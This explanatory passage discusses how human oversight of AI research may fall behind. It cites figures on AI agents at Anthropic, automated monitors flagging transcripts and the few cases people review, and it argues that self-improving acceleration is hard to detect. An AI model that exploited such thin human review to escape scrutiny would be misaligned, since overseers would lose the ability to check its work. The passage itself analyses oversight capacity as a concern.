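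Human oversight would also have to keep up with faster AI research. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Mint reports that automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people received only about 50 of the most serious cases. If AI research went ten times as fast and people could still review only 50 cases a week, the share of the research they saw would fall to a tenth of its previous level.

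A self-sustaining acceleration might also be hard to recognise when it starts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that improvements can begin to amplify one another before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without any such amplification. Recognising it is harder still for outsiders, because companies test their best models internally before releasing them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the recent acceleration is visible only when the data include those unreleased models. Governments that relied on public releases for a warning would therefore have received it later than Anthropic did.
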